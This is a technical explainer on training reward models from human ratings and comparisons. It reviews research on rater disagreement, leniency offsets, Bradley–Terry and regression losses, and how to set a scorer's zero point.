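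To test the method, the team used Anthropic's dataset of chatbot conversations, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts revealed which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then measured r², the share of the variation in value that the answers explain. It was 0.89 for a scorer trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower r² for the mixture indicated a conflict in the data, even though the scorer was not told which criterion applied to which pair.

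The spread can also be used to make a scorer prefer harmful responses less often. The team collected 187 pairs of responses to prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary scorer trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response in 25% of the pairs. A second version of the method, which predicts the probability of each of ten values, preferred it in 32% when the team scored each response by its average predicted value. When they used the bottom 1% of the predicted range instead, the figure fell to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness.

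However, a large spread can mean either that people find an answer hard to judge or that they disagree about it. The method also has to assume a shape for the distribution, because comparisons alone don't determine it.

### Training on data with disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how ordinary scorers handle real disagreement, using individual judgments from two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers. HelpSteer2 has helpfulness scores for 12,000 pairs. The researchers called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

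Three of the researchers then examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded likely reasons for the disagreement. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer in 14% and 24%. The team concludes that most disagreement reflects personal taste, not noise. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody asked the raters for their reasons, and most pairs of answers differ in length or format whether or not those differences caused the disagreement. Asking the same raters again would be a better test.

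The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss, using either one combined label per pair or every rater's judgment separately. They tested the scorers on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Accuracy is the share of raters' preferences that a scorer predicted correctly. The last column is the chance that a scorer ranks a strongly diverging pair as more divisive than a pair without such disagreement. Guessing would give 0.50. For scorers with a single output, the team treated a smaller gap between the two answers' scores as a sign of disagreement.

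| Scorer, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy | Detecting disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Regression, combined labels | 66.9% | 0.49 |
| Regression, all labels | 67.5% | 0.48 |
| Mean and spread, original loss | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, new loss | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The four ordinary scorers are practically tied on accuracy, and none of them detects disagreement. Regression on combined labels put the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when they had strong, opposing preferences. A gap in the second case can be correct, since the averages in the 60/40 example differ by 2.6 points. But a single number per answer can't distinguish a preference that all raters share from an average of opposing preferences.

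Zhang and colleagues improved the mean-and-spread scorer by training it on ties and on the strength of each preference, both of which the original loss ignores. The best detector of divided opinion predicted how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and flagged answers with a high chance of both 1s and 5s. Training this detector requires ratings, so a developer who keeps only the comparisons can't build it.

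### Scorers for particular raters

When tastes differ, a rater model needs a separate scorer for each person or group, and someone must decide how to combine the scorers. Fang and colleagues call the usual statistical model, a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models in unknown proportions, "notoriously difficult to analyze". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the hidden groups and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

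*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that knowing which judgments came from the same person helps even without identifying the groups. Suppose 60% of judgments favor A. If each person chose A 60% of the time, two independent judgments by the same person would both favor A 36% of the time. If 60% of people always chose A and the rest always chose B, both would favor A 60% of the time. The excess over 36% measures how much people differ, and Shirali and colleagues use it to approximately correct the training loss.

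They also give a method that recovers the average preference exactly in the limit, if one person from every group judges every pair. Suppose two groups favor A by gaps of d₁ and d₂. Then

P(both choose A) / P(both choose B) = e^(d₁ + d₂)

so a scorer trained only on unanimous verdicts learns the sum of the gaps, and dividing by two gives the average. In a test with three simulated groups who wanted long, short or medium-length text, an ordinary scorer agreed with the average preference in 89.6% of cases and one trained on unanimous verdicts in 93.9%. The method throws away every disagreement, however. For models trained directly on preferences without a scorer, Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three groups. They suggest training a scorer for each group and averaging the scores, which uses all the data.

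This average still depends on the assumption that more consistent choices reflect stronger preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 between two answers' scores means that a person chooses the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. A careful rater with a mild preference can be as consistent as a careless rater with a strong one, so the method gives more influence to people who are careful rather than to people who exaggerate.

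Recent work on individual raters often uses the PRISM dataset because it records who gave each rating. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) sets out to test whether information about a participant, such as how important they consider factual accuracy, improves predictions of their ratings. *PEBS* (2026) keeps one shared scorer and calibrates its output for each rater, using a form of partial pooling. The shared scorer, trained on data from 1,113 people, predicted 64% of the preferences of 278 others. If the calibration only multiplies scores by a positive number and adds an offset, it can't reverse the order of two answers, so it can correct for differences in how raters use the scale but not for opposite tastes.

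### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, it doesn't matter in the long run which pairs raters compare, provided that the pairs link all the items. When raters have different tastes, the model is usually wrong, and the choice matters even with unlimited data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected logistic loss equals

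constant + average over pairs of the mismatch between p(A, B) and σ(f(A) − f(B))

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average weights each pair by how often raters compared it, so the fit loses accuracy on rare pairs to gain accuracy on common ones.

In the earlier example with items a, b and c, changing how often raters compare each pair changes which item leads, even though the raters and their opinions stay the same. When they compare all three pairs equally often, b leads a by about 0.15. If they compare a with b 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, a and b tie. If they compare a with b ten times as often, a leads by 0.33.

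Adding a few more comparisons with a third answer can reverse the ranking of two others. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups rating three answers. One group values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has a higher average value than the first, 5 against 4.5. Preference learning also ranks the second answer above the first when the third makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons, but ranks it below the first when that share is 4%. They then estimated how political groups valued the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 20% of the questions and the top choice in 9%.

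Regression doesn't have this weakness if it can fit each item separately, because an item's average rating depends on who rated it and not on which other items the developer included.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in average value can be unlimited when the two items in a pair aren't drawn independently, and they see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to that case. Real datasets often violate independence. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM participants first rated answers from up to four chatbots, and the chatbot whose answer they rated highest then supplied both answers at every later turn. Those later pairs never compare two chatbots directly, and each chatbot's answers were judged only by people who had already preferred it.

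More data doesn't remove the error that comes from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to preferences that don't follow it. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that followed the model and others that didn't, and trained a scorer on up to 131,072 comparisons of each kind. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for preferences that followed the model and 6.6 points for those that didn't, although in both cases the scores approached the best Bradley–Terry fit.

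## What follows for reward models trained on human feedback

How much a developer loses by discarding the level of a rating depends on how the scorer will be used. Some uses require only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. Others require comparing answers to different prompts or judging an answer against a fixed standard, and ordinary training on comparisons provides no direct information for either.

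### Uses that need only gaps

Suppose a chatbot drafts five answers to one prompt and a reward model scores them 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7. A developer who wants to show the best answer picks the one that scored 7, and would still pick it if every score were 100 points higher.

Many reinforcement learning methods also ignore the overall level of the scores. They sample several answers to a prompt and reward each one by how far its score is above or below their average. Scores of 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7 average 4, so the answers earn −2, −1, −1, 1 and 3. Adding 100 to every score raises the average by 100 too, so the rewards stay the same. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains language models to handle sensitive information. Its reward models compare every pair of answers to a prompt on a scale from −2 to +2, without computing a level, and an answer's reward is its average margin over the others.

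Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards can change training if the method doesn't subtract the prompt's average reward. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves this for PPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train InstructGPT. PPO learns its own estimate of the expected reward, and if that estimate starts from the same point, two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to different updates.

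The ideal end result is the same, however. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original language model π_ref. The best possible model is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) relies on this cancellation to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

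For the same reason, leniency that regression adds equally to every answer to a prompt usually does little harm in these uses.

### What a shift between prompts breaks

Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is any function of the prompt. The c(x) term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so r and r′ have the same Bradley–Terry loss and the same accuracy on pairs that share a prompt. In the following example, a scorer ranks both pairs correctly despite a large shift for each prompt.

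| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | A | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Simple question | B | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Hard question | C | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| Hard question | D | 1 | +1 | 2 |

If the developer uses these scores to select the better half of the answers as training data, they will keep C and D, the two worst. A search for prompts the chatbot handles badly would return the simple question. A rule that blocks answers scoring below 1.5 would block both good answers and show both bad ones.

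*Poolwise* (2026) describes the problem in terms of variance. In the example, 80% of the variance in true quality lies between the two prompts. If the shift were −2 for the simple question and zero for the hard one, none of the variance in the scores would lie between prompts, but the loss would be the same. In general, a suitable choice of c can make this share anything from zero to just below 100%. A real network's shifts won't be arbitrary, because it tends to treat similar prompts alike, but same-prompt comparisons can't correct whatever shifts it learns.

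Tracking quality over time requires scores that are comparable across prompts only if the prompts change. If a developer tests each month's chatbot on the same 1,000 prompts with the same scorer, the prompt-specific shifts in the scores add the same amount to every monthly average, so they don't affect comparisons between months. If the developer instead averages the scores of real conversations, a move from simple questions to hard ones can look like a change in quality.

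Regression penalises errors in the overall level of a prompt's scores, but it learns that level from the ratings. *Poolwise* shows that squared error pulls the score for each prompt towards the average rating its answers received, which reflects the raters' leniency as well as the answers' quality. This matters for uses that need the level, because Bradley–Terry training on same-prompt pairs leaves the differences between prompts undetermined, and regression on raw ratings can make them reflect differences between raters.

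### Comparisons across prompts

One repair is to compare answers to different prompts. If A answers prompt x₁ and B answers prompt x₂, then

r′(x₁, A) − r′(x₂, B) = r(x₁, A) − r(x₂, B) + c(x₁) − c(x₂)

When a pair compares answers to different prompts, the prompt-level shifts in reward no longer cancel, so the loss can correct them. A developer can derive such pairs from existing ratings. If Anna rated answers to ten prompts in one batch, her leniency cancels from the difference between any two of her ratings, even if the prompts differ. Regression with rater offsets is equivalent to fitting all of these differences for every rater. If raters overlap enough and each applies the same standard to every prompt, the regression recovers each prompt's reward level up to one constant for the whole dataset.

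Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend asking raters to compare answers to different prompts. They argue that raters should make fewer mistakes on these comparisons because the answers usually differ more in quality. Suppose answer quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and average quality has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. The gap between two answers then has a variance of 2 if they share a prompt and 4 if they don't. If quality is normally distributed and a rater chooses the better answer with probability σ(size of the gap), the formula in the paper gives 67.5% correct choices within a prompt and 72.5% across prompts. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for other symmetric, single-peaked distributions.

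Fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean more information, though, because a comparison with an obvious winner gives less information about the size of the gap. In their analysis of how well a network can learn the rewards, Sun and colleagues themselves favor comparing answers fairly close in quality, because the estimated gap becomes unstable when one answer almost always wins.

One experiment compared scorers trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt with scorers trained on pairs of answers to different prompts. Six language models generated the answers, and existing reward models acted as raters, with errors added to their ratings. After training on 40,000 pairs, each scorer chose the best of many answers to a new prompt. The scorers trained on pairs from different prompts chose better answers.

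The benefit of comparing answers across prompts depended on how similar the answers to each prompt were. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful scorer, and adding cross-prompt comparisons helped greatly. The advantage shrank when they paired the best answer with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had about the same average gap as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit.

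The final test only involved choosing between answers to the same prompt, so these experiments don't show that comparisons across prompts recover the level. The simulated raters also had a score for every answer, so they could compare a recipe with a legal summary as easily as two recipes. People may find comparisons across prompts much harder. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that such comparisons make sense if one reward function covers all prompts, but that the function could change so sharply between prompts that learning about one wouldn't help with another.

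### Setting the zero

Another repair is to measure every answer against a reference answer to the same prompt. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses the probability of beating the reference as the reward:

reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference))

The shift cancels, and a reward of 0.5 means the answer is as good as the reference. Rewards are comparable across prompts only if the references are equally good. The reward also flattens near its maximum. An answer 4 log-odds above the reference gets 0.982 and one 6 above it gets 0.998, so a large improvement barely raises the reward. The paper describes this as an advantage in training, because it weakens the incentive to exploit flaws in the reward model.

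A third approach lets raters reject all the answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as one more option with a score of zero. If two drafts have scores of 1 and −0.5, the chance of rejecting both is

1 / (1 + e^1 + e^(−0.5)) = 23%

A positive score means that a typical rater would accept the answer, so a chatbot can decline to answer when every draft scores below zero. In tests, an ordinary system let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers with 32 drafts as with one, probably because more drafts give the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. Stopping at a calibrated threshold cut these failures by 70%.

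However, if raters can reject both drafts, their leniency affects the data again. A lenient rater (b = 1) would reject both drafts 10% of the time and a severe rater (b = −1) 45% of the time, even though both have the same relative preference between the drafts. A developer who uses rejections therefore needs rater offsets or random assignment, just as with ratings. Rho and Lee also expect raters to be stricter about factual questions than creative ones, so a positive score means "good enough for this prompt" and doesn't put answers to different prompts on one scale of quality.

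The developer must also keep the rejections in their natural proportion. Suppose raters reject everything in half of the cases, and the developer discards enough rejections to reduce their share to 20%. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score rises by log 4, or about 1.4, so an answer that deserves −1 now looks acceptable. HelpSteer2-Preference excluded from its training data the pairs that raters had rejected as invalid, which also removed the information about where zero lies.

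A small set of careful ratings can also set the scorer's zero point. For example, 25 people could each rate the same 200 answers, and the developer could fit a line that converts the scorer's output into the average of their ratings for each answer. A single line can't correct shifts that differ between prompts, so the 200 answers should cover every kind of prompt the scorer will be used on, and the developer should check the errors for each kind separately.

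*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds coarse ratings into the training itself. Its scorer gives each answer a probability p(i) for every rating i from 1 to 9, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = sum over i of p_A(i) × [p_B(1) + … + p_B(i − 1)]

Comparisons alone can train this model, but they give little information about where on the scale an answer belongs. The researchers therefore added labels of "bad", "normal" or "good", and trained the scorer to give answers with these labels scores of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. The 32-billion-parameter scorer's average error in confidence fell from 10.6% to 5.2%, and it became better at separating 100 excellent answers from 100 poor ones.

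The effect on ranking was mixed. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers, but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers blame the labels, most of which came from an AI system with only simple manual corrections. In a role-playing task with more detailed labels, a smaller version improved on all four measures. Labels like "good" are still ratings on a three-point scale, so lenient raters can distort the overall level of the scores.

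### Keeping the strength of a preference

A developer who doesn't need a level may still want to know how much better one answer is than another. The margin and scaled losses described earlier use fixed numbers for this, for example treating "much better" as three times as strong as "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns those numbers from the data instead.

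Let g = r(x, A) − r(x, B), and let k be the rater's verdict, from −3 (B is much better) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (A is much better). The model has three positive thresholds, ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, and its probabilities are

P(k) = σ(ζ_(k+1) − g) − σ(ζ_k − g) for k = 1 or 2

P(3) = 1 − σ(ζ₃ − g)

P(0) = σ(ζ₁ − g) − σ(−ζ₁ − g)

For verdicts in favor of B, the formulas are the same with g replaced by −g. Training adjusts the scorer and the thresholds together to minimise

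loss = sum over pairs of −log P(k) + λ × (sum of the squared thresholds)

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A's score is 2 higher than B's. Rounded to the nearest percent, the model gives a 27% chance to "much better", 35% to "better", 20% to "slightly better", 11% to "about equal" and 8% to all the verdicts in favor of B. If the rater says "slightly better", the loss is 1.63 and training narrows the gap. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would widen it, because that loss pushes the scores further apart after any win. The term with λ stops the scores and thresholds from growing without limit when the scorer fits every verdict.

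Afsharrad and colleagues compared this loss with three older ones on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. The figures in the table are average accuracy on RewardBench. The soft-label loss treats each verdict as a fixed probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference.

| Training data and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama 8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
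| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned thresholds have the best average, 78.5 against 76.8 for the scaled loss, but they come first in only three of the six rows. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The clearest advantage of learned thresholds is that nobody has to guess the size of a margin.

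The paper also reports that when the new scorer ranked two answers wrongly, the average gap between their scores was 87% smaller than with plain Bradley–Terry. But the two scorers use different units, and the penalty on the thresholds keeps the new scorer's gaps small. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry scores by eight would have shrunk its average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by about the same percentage without changing any rankings.

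Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is, because people often decide faster when they strongly prefer one answer. But some people are faster than others at everything, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within one rater's work. If Anna took 1 second to choose between one pair of answers and 3 seconds for another, the loss encourages a larger gap between the scores of the first pair. The loss uses only the order of the times, so doubling all of a rater's times would not change it.

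With simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. Response times from real raters worked poorly. Those raters also had to state how strong each preference was and justify it, so the recorded time probably covered much more than the choice. Ranking pairs by how many of four raters agreed worked better, adding 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Using the raters' statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant.

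Stated strength contains some information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the strength stated by some raters in HelpSteer3 predicts whether another rater will prefer the same answer. However, the result doesn't show that the steps between the labels are equal. It also doesn't show whether a strong label means that the difference in quality is large or only that it is easy to notice.

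### What "slightly better" means to different raters

Strength labels such as "much better" can reintroduce differences in how raters use a scale, but not constant leniency, which still cancels when one rater compares two answers. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven people compared AI-generated videos, and one of them chose "much better" in 5.2% of comparisons while another chose it in 62.6%. If both saw similar pairs and their impressions of the difference were normally distributed, the first person needed a difference about four times as large as the second did before choosing "much better".

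An emphatic rater exaggerates in both directions, so this habit doesn't favor either answer in a pair. But it can reverse a ranking when different raters judge different pairs. Suppose A is slightly better than C, and B is clearly better than C. If an emphatic rater calls A "much better" than C and a cautious one calls B "slightly better", a scorer that takes both labels literally will rank A above B.

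Shared thresholds like those of Afsharrad and colleagues don't correct for a rater who consistently says "much better". They tested robustness by moving labels up or down one step at random, and accuracy changed little, but random errors are a poor model of a consistent habit. A one-step error also can't reverse a preference; at most, it turns a slight preference into a tie.

The remedy is to fit separate thresholds for each rater, or a single factor per rater that scales the shared thresholds, and to pool these estimates across raters if they have judged only a few pairs. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) does something similar for questions about mental health care, adding an offset and a slope for each expert to the Bradley–Terry model. With these additions, the model always ranked the answer that the question's author preferred among the top three of five, whereas the ordinary model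 sometimes ranked it last. *ResponseRank* avoids estimating thresholds by using only the rank order of the labels within each rater's work.

### A practical procedure

The mechanisms suggest a way to find out which method suits a particular dataset.

1. Record the rater, the batch, the time and the order of presentation with every judgment. A developer can't form within-rater pairs or estimate offsets without this information, and can't reliably reconstruct it later.

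2. Assign answers to raters at random, and mix chatbots and kinds of prompt within each batch. This turns leniency into noise, which more data can reduce. If only doctors can judge medical answers, give each doctor answers from every chatbot, so that a doctor's severity doesn't count against one of them.

3. Have all raters judge a shared set of about 25 answers, and repeat some of these answers in later batches. Choose answers that cover the full range of quality and, if the scorer needs a level, the full range of prompts.

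4. Use the shared answers to estimate how much leniency varies. If there are m of them, then

   Var(b) ≈ (variance of the raters' averages) − Var(e)/m

   where Var(e) is the variance that remains after removing each rater's and each answer's average. For example, if the raters' averages have a variance of 0.20, Var(e) is 0.50 and m is 25, then Var(b) is about 0.18. That is 0.36 times Var(e), below the 0.57 at which signs become more informative than raw ratings for small gaps. With random assignment, raw ratings would be the better of those two options.

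5. Form pairs only within the same rater and batch, and give each pair a weight of about 1/n if the rater judged n answers. Include pairs that span different prompts if the scorer needs a level.

6. Run the three-way test described earlier on the same judgments, with raw regression, regression with an offset for each rater and batch, and the Bradley–Terry model on the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model does better than regression with offsets, differences in scale use are a likely reason.

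7. Test the scorers on raters and prompts that they didn't see in training. If the same raters appear in both sets, a scorer that has learned their leniency will look better than it is. Measure accuracy on within-rater pairs, and test the level separately against the average ratings of several new raters, because same-prompt accuracy can't reveal a wrong level.

### Choosing a method

Raw regression is good enough if every rater judges every answer, or if answers are assigned to raters at random and leniency varies little. It is also the simplest way to get an absolute score. Regression with an offset for each rater is a better default when each rater has judged dozens of answers and the raters overlap, since it removes constant leniency while keeping the size of the gaps between answers and the differences between prompts.

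Comparisons are the better choice when raters use the scale in very different ways, or when seeing two answers together makes people much more accurate. They are also safer if the dataset won't record who made each judgment. One person makes each direct comparison, so that person's leniency cancels out, whereas anonymous ratings can't be corrected for leniency afterwards. If raters have different tastes, the choice between comparisons and ratings also determines whether strong preferences count for more than mild ones, and no test of accuracy can settle whether they should.

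Developers can collect both ratings and comparisons without doubling the work. In *Cheems* (2025), which describes reward models for Chinese, raters first scored each answer and then directly compared only those with equal scores, where ratings are least informative. They also checked the final ranking against their scores and resolved any contradictions.

A language model can rate every answer. If one version of one model does so, its constant severity shifts all the scores equally and is no reason to prefer comparisons. If several models or versions supply ratings, each needs its own offset, but it takes little extra work to have them all rate a shared set of answers from which to estimate the offsets.

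Comparisons may still be more precise. *TaP* (2025) used them for its language model raters for that reason, even though they require more judgments, and averaged the scores over both orders of presentation to reduce the effect of position. Comparing every pair of eight answers in both orders takes 56 judgments, while rating each answer once takes eight. Ratings from language models often tie, but a developer can recover finer differences by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. In the tests in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, using only the most likely rating lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of ties.

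Neither format makes a language model's standard match a human one. If a threshold has to reflect what people find acceptable, people need to rate at least the small set of answers used to set the zero point of the scale.
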